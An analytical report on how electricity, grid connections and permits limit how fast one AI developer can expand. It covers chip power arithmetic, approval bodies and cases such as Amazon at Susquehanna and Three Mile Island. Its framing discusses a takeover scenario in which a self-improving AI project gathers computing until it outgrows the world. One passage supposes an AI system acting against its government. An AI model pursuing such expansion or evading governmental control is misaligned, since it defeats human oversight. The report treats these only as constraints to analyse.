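# Electricity and grid access as a limit on the growth of a single AI project

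## What a gigawatt AI campus needs, and who has to approve it

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of neighboring buildings, full of chips specialized for training and running AI systems. Companies usually give its size in units of electric power, because power determines how many chips a site can run. The largest campuses passed 1 gigawatt (GW) during 2026, and utilities have little experience with customers that large. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) write in *From Barrier to Bridge* that a data center drew less than 100 megawatts (MW), or 0.1 GW, before the AI boom, and that all of California draws 30 to 40 GW on a typical day.

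A developer that wants more computing has to find more electricity, and others control most of the supply. Utilities own the wires, public bodies license the power plants, and a few manufacturers make the turbines and transformers. How quickly one developer could get more power matters to the industry, and also to a scenario that writers on AI risk have long discussed. In that scenario, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and the project running it pulls ahead of its competitors and uses its lead to get more and more computing until it outgrows the rest of the world. Better algorithms could let such a project make some progress on the chips it already has. To go further, it would need new chips and enough electricity to run them at a particular place by a particular date.

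Cruzes (2026) argues in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that capital alone does not determine where anyone can build AI, because grids, substations and permits move much more slowly than computing. Ostrovsky (2026) is less concerned in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, arguing that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Cruzes is writing about how long it takes to get power and Ostrovsky about whether operators will pay for it. Neither establishes how far money or government backing could shorten the wait, or what happens when an authority refuses approval.

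### Power, energy and design load

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A campus that draws a constant 1 gigawatt (GW) uses 1 gigawatt-hour every hour and 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) equates a gigawatt with the supply of 750,000 US homes.

Customers pay largely for the energy they use, but a utility that promises firm service must be able to meet their highest power draw in the worst hour of the year, even if their average draw is much lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates that their average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A campus with a design load of 1 GW would therefore use about 5.3 to 7.0 terawatt-hours a year, but the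 utility would still have to plan for the full gigawatt.

### From one chip to a campus

A campus's design load is calculated from its number of chips. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, lists the design power of Nvidia's GB300, a current AI chip, at 1,400 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,944 watts per chip when the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking are included. Switches between servers and management computers add another 14%. Multiplying this total by the number of chips gives the site's IT power, meaning the power of all its computing equipment.

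Cooling, lighting and power conversion losses add to the IT load. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total consumption to that of its IT equipment. PUE is usually averaged over a period, but calculating a design load requires peak PUE, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines as total facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Peak PUE tends to be higher than the average because cooling uses more power on hot summer days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

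Design load = number of chips × server watts per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE

| Stage | Watts per GB300 chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 1,400 | 140 MW |
| With its share of the server | 1,944 | 194 MW |
| All IT equipment | 2,216 | 222 MW |
| Whole site, peak PUE 1.2 | 2,659 | 266 MW |
| Whole site, peak PUE 1.4 | 3,103 | 310 MW |

Run backward, the same arithmetic gives a campus with a design load of 1 GW room for roughly 320,000 to 375,000 of these chips.

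Two outside figures support the server number. Lenovo rates a rack of 72 such chips at 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155, or 1,875 to 2,153 watts per chip. SpaceX, the parent company of Elon Musk's AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), reported in its stock-market filing that one cluster of 110,000 GB300s had 220 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) treats this as server power, which gives 2,000 watts per chip. The cooling estimate is less certain because, as Epoch AI notes, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

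Press reports often give a power figure for a data center without saying what it covers. The SpaceX cluster's 110,000 chips need 220 MW for the servers alone, about 250 MW for all IT equipment and, at a peak PUE of 1.4, about 350 MW in total, which is the load that lines and generators have to supply.

### How large the biggest sites are, and how fast they have grown

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest operating site, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November, New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, had overtaken it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the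 order of the top two is far from certain. With cooling included at Epoch AI's default ratios, Colossus 2 would need more power than New Carlisle, about 1,320 MW compared with about 1,240 MW.

The power requirements of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Their computing performance grew faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, because chips improved. If these trends continued, the largest machine of 2030 would need 9 GW. Ostrovsky puts the largest US power plant at around 7 GW, and expects developers to work around this limit by linking several campuses with optical fiber.

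Individual sites can grow much faster than the trend for a while. Colossus 2 went from cleared land in February 2025 to 239 MW that October and 946 MW the following June, partly because xAI installed its own gas turbines. Sites now under construction suggest somewhat slower growth ahead. The biggest on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, whereas annual doubling from New Carlisle's present size would give nearly 3 GW by then. But Epoch AI lists only projects that have broken ground, so a faster builder could still appear.

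For the scenario of one project pulling ahead, a developer's total power across all its sites matters more than the power at any single site. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power. The best available number for Anthropic is 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, but it is somewhat suspect because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its own investors. Contracted capacity far exceeds working capacity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI had signed for 10 GW in the United States, about five times what it was running four months earlier.

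OpenAI, the largest user of AI computing, had an estimated 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates its computing as the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick, with Google DeepMind close behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the world total at about 20 million. To match everyone else combined, OpenAI would have had to grow more than tenfold while the others stood still. At the same efficiency, that would take about 20 GW of IT power, or 24 to 28 GW with cooling, which is a little less than California's typical demand. The figure would be lower with more efficient chips and higher if competitors also grew.

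### From the power plant to the data hall

A transformer at the power plant raises the voltage of the electricity, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation at or near the campus, where other transformers lower the voltage. On the campus, cables and switchgear distribute the power to the data halls. In the first moments of an outage, batteries supply power until backup generators, usually diesel, take over.

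Any part of the power supply chain can run short. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) identifies transmission and substation capacity, rather than generation, as the main barrier for data centers now. According to the same analysis, unconstrained data center growth could leave the United States short of supply by 2028, so the shortage may well shift to generation. It forecasts that US data center capacity of all kinds will grow from about 62 GW in March 2026 to about 152 GW by 2030.

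Grid engineers worry about how fast a campus's demand can change as well as how large it is. Millions of small customers switch things on and off at different moments, so their fluctuations largely cancel. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips work in sync, so a whole campus can change its draw by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Bashir and colleagues describe a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024, after which about 1.5 GW of data center load dropped off the grid almost at once. They also calculate that a 10 GW campus would draw the equivalent of 6% of peak demand in PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington DC, 12% in ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, and 39% in New England. Serving a customer that large requires strengthening lines far from the campus.

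### Who has to agree

No single office licenses an AI campus in the United States. The developer needs separate commercial contracts and government permits.

| Body | What it decides | When the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Whether and when it can serve the load, and who pays for new lines and substations | For any grid supply |
| Grid operator | Whether the regional network can carry the new load or the new plant | For grid supply, in regions that have one |
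| State utility commission | The utility's rates and special contracts and, in many states, its new plants and lines | Mainly where an investor-owned utility serves the site |
| FERC, the federal energy regulator | Rules for interstate transmission and for connecting most large plants; certificates for interstate gas pipelines | Often indirectly, through the grid operator or pipeline company |
| Air regulator, usually a state or county agency | The air permit for turbines and backup generators | Almost always |
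| Local zoning board or council | Whether the land may hold a data center or a power plant | Almost always |
| Gas pipeline company | Whether it has capacity to spare, and on what terms it will build a connection | For a gas plant on site |

The list of approvals depends on the campus's location and design. State commissions mostly don't regulate city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, and most of FERC's authority over electricity doesn't apply in ERCOT. An islanded campus, which has its own plant and no grid connection, doesn't have to deal with the utility or the grid operator, but it does have to deal with the pipeline company and get an air permit that is harder to obtain. Even a campus that buys all its electricity from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its diesel generators pollute when they run.

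Two parties outside the table also matter. Equipment makers don't have to approve the project, but a developer that can't get a turbine or a transformer has no power supply. The AI developer is often a tenant. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the firm that applies to the utility may have other customers to serve and may make its own decision about how much to risk on one of them.

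AI companies and utilities also want different things. Bashir and colleagues describe an AI industry that values speed to market and can absorb large mistakes, and utilities that plan ten or more years ahead, with profits capped by regulators and an obligation to serve customers. A utility gains little from building quickly. If it builds for a campus that never opens, it has to recover the cost from someone, which is why, as Osmonbekov reports, utilities now ask data center developers for more money in advance.

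### Why customers and power plants wait in different queues

When a new power plant connects to the grid, engineers study whether the surrounding lines can carry its output and what happens if a line fails. The plant's owner typically pays for some of any grid upgrades needed. Because most plants sell into interstate wholesale markets, FERC sets the rules for connecting them across most of the country.

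Before a new data center can draw power from the grid, a study has to show that lines and substations can deliver its full design load during the hour when the grid is most strained. Someone also has to establish that there is enough generation to cover that load. The local utility traditionally runs the process because connecting customers grew out of its duty under state law to serve its territory.

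The distinction matters when reading statistics. Osmonbekov cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on the wait for power plants, which found that US projects that began operating in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier. Data center companies typically ask for supply within about two years, and Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, whom Osmonbekov interviewed, expects 50 to 60% of their projects to miss their dates. This is one practitioner's forecast, and nobody has yet measured the outcome.

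The queues are separate, but delays in one can cause delays in the other. In a region without enough generation, a customer with a finished substation may still have to wait for someone else's power plant. A developer can reduce this dependence by building its own plant, but if the plant will also export power to the grid, the campus may face both studies. S&P Global counts 134 projects that plan to put power supply beside a data center, and expects on-site sources, mainly gas, to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. Most developers treat on-site power as a stopgap until they get a grid connection.

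A data center can also start sooner by accepting non-firm service, a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot reliably serve, so the alternative may be to wait years. Ostrovsky gives an estimate that the grid could have 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at the right hours, but adds that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it.

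### Active help, ordinary process and refusal

How long a developer waits depends heavily on how the bodies in the table treat its project. Under active help, they use their authority in the project's favor: a utility builds plants for it, a regulator shortens a review, or a government tells others to give it priority. Under ordinary process, the project gets the same rules, fees and place in line as any comparable customer, and the developer can pay for faster treatment only where the rules allow it. Refusal means that at least one body whose consent the project needs withholds or withdraws that consent, or orders the site to stop.

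A developer refused by one body usually has other options. If the utility turns it down, it may still be able to get gas and an air permit for on-site turbines, and if it can't get the air permit, it may find a grid connection in another state. An AI system acting against the will of its government would be in a harder position, because the same authorities could act against all its sites at once.

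Each case below lists the megawatts gained, the months taken, the approvals needed, and who could have stopped the project. Sometimes fewer parties could have stopped it than the list of approvals suggests, because a regulator may discover a power plant only after it has started running. The regulator still has legal authority over the plant, but refusing approval at that point means shutting down a working site.

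## What electricity costs an AI developer, and whether it can outbid other users

Most current estimates put electricity at less than a tenth of the yearly cost of a large AI data center. An operator can therefore pay far more for it than a factory can and still make a profit. In the United States, however, a grid connection is much harder to buy than the electricity itself.

### Electricity's share of the yearly cost

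At $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a campus that draws a constant 1 GW would use 8.76 million MWh a year and pay about $526 million for it. Its chips and buildings cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that a US data center with 1 GW of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, costs about $8.5 billion a year in total. That yearly total includes 24% of the purchase price of servers and networking equipment and 13% of the price of the buildings, to cover replacement and the cost of capital.

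Epoch AI assumes 71% average utilization and an average PUE of 1.14, which gives electricity use of 7.1 million MWh. It also assumes a price of $83.40 per MWh, an average of state industrial prices weighted toward states with more data center projects. Electricity then costs about $590 million, and everything else about $7.9 billion. Only the power price varies in the table below.

| Power price per MWh | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Electricity's share |
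|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.43 billion | $8.3 billion | 5% |
| $83.40 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| $167 (double) | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| $417 (fivefold) | $2.96 billion | $10.9 billion | 27% |

Doubling the power price would make computing 7% more expensive, and a fivefold rise would make it 28% more so. Electricity's share of the total cost also depends on how long the equipment lasts. If chips need replacing after three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost rises to about $13 billion a year and electricity falls to 4.5% of it. If they last seven years, the total is about $7 billion a year and electricity's share is 8.4%.

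Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, has a higher estimate for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. It expects a 1 GW site to cost up to $47 billion to build and about $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. With Epoch AI's yearly charges, electricity would be 10 to 12% of the cost. Much of the difference comes from the power price, since $1.3 billion a year works out to nearly $150 per MWh if the site draws a constant gigawatt.

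The data center company TeraWulf is building a 482 MW site for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky. In an energy plan it had to submit to the state, the company expects a 3% local tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year and a 6% state tax to raise about $14 million (TeraWulf, 2026). Both figures imply a yearly electricity bill of roughly $233 million. The buildings will cost $3.5 to $4 billion and Anthropic's computing equipment about $10 billion. If these costs are converted to yearly charges at Epoch AI's rates, electricity comes to about 7.5% of the yearly total, or slightly less with staff and maintenance included.

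These figures support Ostrovsky's argument that energy costs little compared with hardware, and they help explain why computing isn't necessarily cheapest where electricity is. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centers than China, despite China's reputation for cheaper power, though the gap would narrow if China had unrestricted access to better Nvidia chips.

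### Electricity per chip-hour

Cloud rental prices allow the same comparison for a single chip. A GB300 and its share of the site draw at most about 3.1 kilowatts, which costs 26 cents an hour at $83.40 per MWh. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median list price of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for the newest generation of chips, so electricity takes about 5% of the rent. That group includes a gaming card as well as Nvidia's and AMD's server chips, so the median is a rough guide to the rental price of a GB300.

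Older chips bring in less rental income per unit of electricity. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. That gives 1.75 kilowatts, or about 15 cents of electricity an hour, which is 9% of the $1.60 median hourly price that Sarı reports for chips released from 2020 to 2023. But the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour depending on the supplier, so electricity could be anywhere from 2% to 10% of the price.

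### The highest power price an operator could pay

An operator breaks even when the rent from a chip covers its electricity and all its other costs. This gives a ceiling on the power price:

Highest power price = (rent per chip-hour − other costs per chip-hour) ÷ electricity used per chip-hour

In Epoch AI's model, the other costs come to $7.9 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT power. A gigawatt runs about 451,000 GB300s, or 3.95 billion chip-hours a year, so these costs are $2.00 per chip-hour. The true figure is probably a little higher because the model uses the older GB200. The calculations below assume that a chip draws its full 3.1 kilowatts even when nobody has rented it.

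| Rent per hour | Hours rented out | Equipment life | Highest power price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.45 | 100% | Epoch AI's standard | about $1,110 |
| $5.45 | 70% | Epoch AI's standard | about $585 |
| $5.45 | 70% | 3 years | about $220 |
| $2.31 | 100% | Epoch AI's standard | about $100 |
| $2.31 | 70% | Epoch AI's standard | none: a loss even with free power |

The $2.31 in the last two rows is the rental price of a B200, another recent Nvidia chip, in early March 2026. Tunguz reports that the price had reached $4.95 six weeks later. The limit on what an operator can pay for electricity can therefore rise from $100 to more than $900 per MWh in that time without any change in the power market. An AI company's ability to outbid other users depends on demand for computing staying strong, but an electricity contract may run for 20 years.

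List prices for short rentals probably overstate what most operators earn, since large tenants usually get discounts for long contracts. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster in the current market to buying drugs, so some buyers would presumably pay more than the list price if they could find the chips.

An operator that already owns its chips can pay even more for electricity. It has spent the purchase price, so it is better off running the chips as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. At a rent of $5.45 an hour, electricity alone would use up that income at about $1,760 per MWh. A developer that uses the chips for its own research may value them above the market rent, particularly if it is racing a competitor and would otherwise lose months of computing.

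### What smelters, other industry and households pay

Aluminum smelters make a good comparison because they also use hundreds of megawatts around the clock. According to Steel Market Update's *Wittbecker on Aluminum* (2025), North American smelters need 14.8 MWh to make a metric ton of metal, so each $10 increase in the price per MWh adds $148 to the cost of a ton. S&P Global reports that Molly Beerman, chief financial officer of the aluminum producer Alcoa, told investors in December 2025 that the company looks for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centers pay more than $100. The Aluminum Association's *Powering Up American Aluminum* (2025) estimates that a new smelter would need at least 20 years of power at $40 per MWh or less, and the association says technology companies now commit to paying $115 or more. The association is lobbying for cheaper power, but Alcoa's figures are similar.

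| User | Power price per MWh | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | $30–40 | Alcoa's target |
| TeraWulf's Hawesville data center | about $55 | Its tax forecast, at a constant 482 MW |
| Average industrial customer | $83 | State averages for 2024, weighted by Epoch AI |
| Data centers on new long-term contracts | $100–115 and upward | Alcoa and the Aluminum Association |
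| Household served by Kentucky Power | $161 | Average monthly bill |
| AI operator's limit | $220–1,110 | The break-even calculation, at $5.45 an hour |

The Hawesville figure would be $69 to $92 if the site averaged 60 to 80% of its maximum draw and the bill stayed the same. Even so, the figure suggests that data centers don't always pay the $100 or more that the aluminum industry fears.

The household price comes from Mountain Citizen's *Electricity bills going up for Kentucky Power customers*, which reports an average bill of $194.13 a month for 1,208 kilowatt-hours. Households pay more per unit than smelters do, partly because they need a local network of small lines. Most would still struggle to pay a price that an AI operator could afford. If their rate rose fivefold, to about $800 per MWh, the average bill would be about $970 a month.

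An aluminum smelter's revenue limits what it can pay for electricity. The Reuters column *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts* (Home, 2026) gives a US metal price of $5,300 a ton. At 14.8 MWh per ton, the smelter earns $358 per MWh before ore, labor and other costs. A GB300 rented out at $5.45 an hour earns about $1,760 per MWh.

Century Aluminum ran a smelter in Hawesville until June 2022, when its power cost had more than tripled from the historical average (Fastmarkets, *Century’s Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*). Century expected to restart within about a year, but power never became cheap enough. In early 2026 it sold the site to TeraWulf for $200 million (Metalnomist, *Century Hawesville Aluminum Smelter Sale Signals a Shift*, 2026), and Anthropic signed a 20-year lease that July.

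The smelter had been closed for almost four years before its sale to TeraWulf, because the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, so the sale ended only the chance of a restart. Home blames competition from big technology companies for the plant not reopening despite a very high metal price. But $2,290 of that $5,300 price was a premium over the world price, which Home attributes to US import tariffs, and a smelter that needs 20 years of cheap power can't count on the tariffs lasting that long.

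Beerman doesn't think Alcoa's existing smelters compete directly with data centers, but expects new smelters to have a harder time. A plant planned for Oklahoma would make 750,000 tons of aluminum a year and use about 11 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than a campus drawing a constant gigawatt. Its backers had no power contract when Home wrote. S&P Global counts four active US smelters, down from 25 in 2000. Most of that decline came before the AI boom, so data centers are adding to a problem that smelters already had.

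### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

In March 2024 Amazon's cloud business paid the power company Talen Energy $650 million for a data center campus next to Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Amazon also signed a long-term contract for the plant's electricity. Energy Connects' *US Regulator Rejects Amazon-Talen Nuclear Power Agreement* gives the campus's planned size as 960 MW. The plant's two reactors have a combined capacity of 2,520 MW, more than enough for the campus.

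Amazon's data center was to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, ahead of the meter that records what the plant sends to the grid. A direct connection can save a developer the wait for new transmission lines, but it raises the question of whether the data center should pay for the grid at all. Data Center Dynamics' *FERC blocks plan for Susquehanna nuclear plant interconnection to Amazon data center* traces the arrangement to a 2015 connection agreement, which the parties amended in February 2023 to add 150 MW of load beside the reactors. By 2024 the agreement allowed 300 MW.

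In June 2024 PJM, the regional grid operator, asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW. Two utility groups, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected, arguing that the data center would still depend on the grid, that the proposal did not fit any existing class of service, and that PJM had explained the engineering poorly. Opponents also warned that other customers could face higher rates. If a large nuclear plant sells its output privately, other plants, which may be more expensive, have to replace that electricity in the wholesale market.

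On November 1, 2024, FERC refused the request by two votes to one. Power Magazine's *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load* reports that Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See formed the majority and Chairman Willie Phillips dissented. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this contract should depart from the standard terms, but it did not ban direct connections in general. Phillips thought PJM had dealt with the reliability concerns and called the order "a step backward" for reliability and national security.

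Talen asked FERC to reconsider its refusal, and Reuters' *Talen Energy to appeal FERC's rejection of Amazon data center deal* (2024) reported in December that the company would contest it. FERC upheld the refusal on April 10, 2025, again by two votes to one, with two of the five commissioners not taking part (American Nuclear Society, *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement*). The refusal left the original 300 MW in place, and Talen said it could still develop the first phases (ENR, *FERC Rejects Grid Connection Pact for Amazon Pa. Data Centers*).

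On June 11, 2025, the companies restructured the deal as a "front-of-the-meter" contract, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online compilation. Under such a contract, the plant sends its electricity to the grid, and the customer draws an equal amount over the utility's lines and pays the usual charges for using them. These charges were unlikely to deter Amazon. TeraWulf expects to pay a little over $10 million a year for transmission at Hawesville, or about $2.40 per MWh at full load. Even several times that would hardly change the cost of computing.

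Two FERC commissioners blocked an extra 180 MW for a campus Amazon had bought beside a power plant, even though the plant's owner wanted to sell the power and PJM, the grid operator, had filed the request itself. They rejected only a particular kind of connection, and Amazon could go on buying the plant's power once it accepted ordinary grid service. That solution came a year after PJM's request. Other developers were also left unsure what they could build beside a power plant in PJM until FERC took up general rules.

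### Microsoft and the restart at Three Mile Island

In September 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract with Constellation Energy for the output of Three Mile Island Unit 1, an 835 MW reactor in Pennsylvania that had shut down in 2019. Aluminum Market Update says Constellation will invest $1.6 billion in the restart, and cites market estimates that Microsoft will pay about $100 per MWh. At that price, the reactor would bring in about $730 million a year in revenue if it ran at full output.

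The grid connection could have taken longer than the repairs. Earlier projections had the plant coming online only in 2031, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. Constellation now plans to restart the plant before the end of 2027, according to Acharya's *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (2026).

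The federal government has also lent Constellation $1 billion. On September 28, 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, had found no significant environmental impact. Constellation had asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments, which would let the reactor run until April 2034. Microsoft's 20-year contract starts in 2027 and runs well past that date, so Microsoft is also relying on a later extension.

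The reactor will supply the grid rather than any one data center. Microsoft's sites in Virginia, Ohio and Chicago still need their own connections, and the contract doesn't move them forward in any utility's queue.

| Case | Power | Time | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf at Hawesville | 482 MW, over existing lines | Four months from filing the power contract to approval | The two local cooperatives or the state commission |
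| Amazon at Susquehanna | 300 MW kept; 180 MW more refused | A year from PJM's request to a restructured contract | FERC, which did stop the larger direct connection |
| Microsoft at Three Mile Island | 835 MW, delivered to the grid | About three years, if the restart stays on schedule | The NRC or state environmental regulators; FERC could have delayed it |

### Why utilities don't auction connections

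A utility has a duty to serve everyone in its territory, which the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin says includes data centers, so it can't simply drop a factory or a town because an AI company offers more. It also can't charge whatever a customer is willing to pay, since a regulator or the utility's own board has to approve its rates. When Kentucky's commission approved the Hawesville contract, it found the rates "fair, just and reasonable" and the protection for other customers adequate, according to News From The States, but it did not ask whether anyone else would have paid more.

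Utilities may also have little to gain from a high bid. The Hawesville site gets its power through Big Rivers, a cooperative owned by its member utilities. TeraWulf will pay Big Rivers more than $15 million a year on top of the cost of the electricity. Once Big Rivers has earned the margin its regulator allows, 60% of any excess pays down past costs that customers still owe, and 40% comes off customers' bills. An investor-owned utility has more reason to want a large customer, because it earns a regulated return on the lines and plants it builds.

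Wholesale electricity is sold at a market price. Big Rivers will buy TeraWulf's supply from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, and pass on the full cost. TeraWulf bears the risk of rising prices, and its tenant's business could survive a very large increase. A developer with enough money can usually buy the electricity it needs, as long as there is electricity for sale and a line to carry it.

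In a severe shortage, price no longer determines who gets power. If MISO declares its highest emergency level and orders cuts, Big Rivers can cut off the data center before its rural customers, even though the data center could pay many times what they do. TeraWulf agreed to this form of non-firm service in its contract.

Paying more for electricity also doesn't get a substation built immediately. If a line has no spare capacity, an auction could decide who uses it, but someone would still have to build another line to serve more demand.

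### What a rich buyer can still do

The fastest way to get power is often to buy a site that already has a grid connection. TeraWulf's $200 million purchase of the Hawesville site works out to about $415,000 per megawatt of grid capacity, and is less than 2% of what it and Anthropic plan to spend on buildings and equipment. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) received the power contract on April 14, 2026, and approved it on August 21, without granting TeraWulf's request for a faster review. Four months is a short review for nearly half a gigawatt, and it was possible mainly because the power lines were already there.

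Such sites are limited in number, and so are closed power plants that could reopen. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* lists three reactors totaling 2.25 GW. OpenAI would have needed more than ten times that to match the rest of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Buying a plant that is already running doesn't add to the total supply. The buyer gets a claim on the plant's output and the previous customers have to find a replacement, which is what worried Talen's opponents.

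A developer can also pay for new equipment. TeraWulf will cover all the transmission upgrades at Hawesville and provide a guarantee worth twice its highest monthly bill, so the utility has little to lose if the project fails. Developers could afford even very high equipment prices. The bank Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data center's capital cost and transformers about 5% (cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*). Paying double for all of them would therefore raise the capital cost by about 11%. That could move a developer ahead of other buyers if the manufacturer is free to sell to the highest bidder, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to make the equipment.

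The third option is to pay other customers to use less. Some factories already sell this service to the grid. A Kentucky Public Service Commission *Order* (2026) from March concerns a contract that would let a paper mill offer load reductions in MISO's market. At current chip rental prices, an AI operator could in theory pay a smelter $358 per MWh, the smelter's entire revenue, to stand idle and still make money, provided the operator kept most of its chips rented out and the chips lasted longer than three years.

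The deal would require enough transmission capacity between the two sites, and the smelter's power contract would have to allow it. The smelter's owner would also want compensation for the risk of not reopening. Alcoa estimates that restarting one idle 54,000-ton-a-year production line in Indiana would cost about $100 million and take a couple of years. Long-term agreements with a few large factories therefore seem more realistic than paying them to shut down for a few months.

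Buying out households would be much harder, and politicians are already trying to shield them from the cost of data centers. In August 2026 Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, signed an order requiring TeraWulf to show that other customers would not bear its energy costs. The Daily Upside reports that Pennsylvania lawmakers from both parties are working on a bill to protect residents from price increases caused by data centers.

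## How much power a large workforce of AI researchers would draw

A developer that wanted AI to do its research would run many copies of the same model at once. Under mid-range assumptions, a 1 GW campus could run about 3 million copies, so electricity is unlikely to limit how many automated researchers a large developer can have. Their experiments could need far more power than the researchers themselves. Economists disagree about how much extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

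### From tokens to copies per megawatt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A copy of a model has to generate a certain number of tokens per second to reason through a problem, write code and respond to the results. One chip can serve many copies because it loads each part of the model from memory once and then uses that part to compute the next token for all of them. Adding copies raises the chip's total output but slows each copy, and every copy takes up memory for the text it is working on.

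Copies per megawatt = (1,000 ÷ kilowatts per chip) × (tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy)

Suppose that each chip serves ten copies of the AI. A GB300 needs up to 3.1 kilowatts, including servers, networking and cooling. At that level, a gigawatt powers about 320,000 chips, which run about 3.2 million copies. An estimate of 1.3 kilowatts per chip would raise this to about 770,000 chips and 7.7 million copies, but a GB300 draws more than 1.3 kilowatts by itself.

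The number of copies each chip can run is much less certain than the power it draws. The token rates below are assumptions. They cover a wide range because throughput depends on the size of the model, the length of the text each copy keeps in memory and how fast the copies have to work. All three cases use 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second each copy needs | 100 | 50 | 25 |
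| Tokens per second each chip delivers | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Copies per chip | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Copies per megawatt | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Copies on a 1 GW campus | 320,000 | 3.2 million | 32 million |

The low case applies to a very large model run at high speed, with few copies sharing each chip. The high case applies to a small or very efficient model whose copies spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time worker's 40, so even in the low case the copies on a 1 GW campus would work as many hours as more than a million full-time workers.

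### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic gave one of the few public counts of an AI research workforce. The company had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Each agent is a copy of a model that can run code and take other actions as well as write text.

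At the rates in the table, 30,000 agents would draw about 93 MW in the low case, 9 MW in the middle case and 1 MW in the high case. Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, so the low case would use about 7% of its power and the middle case less than 1%.

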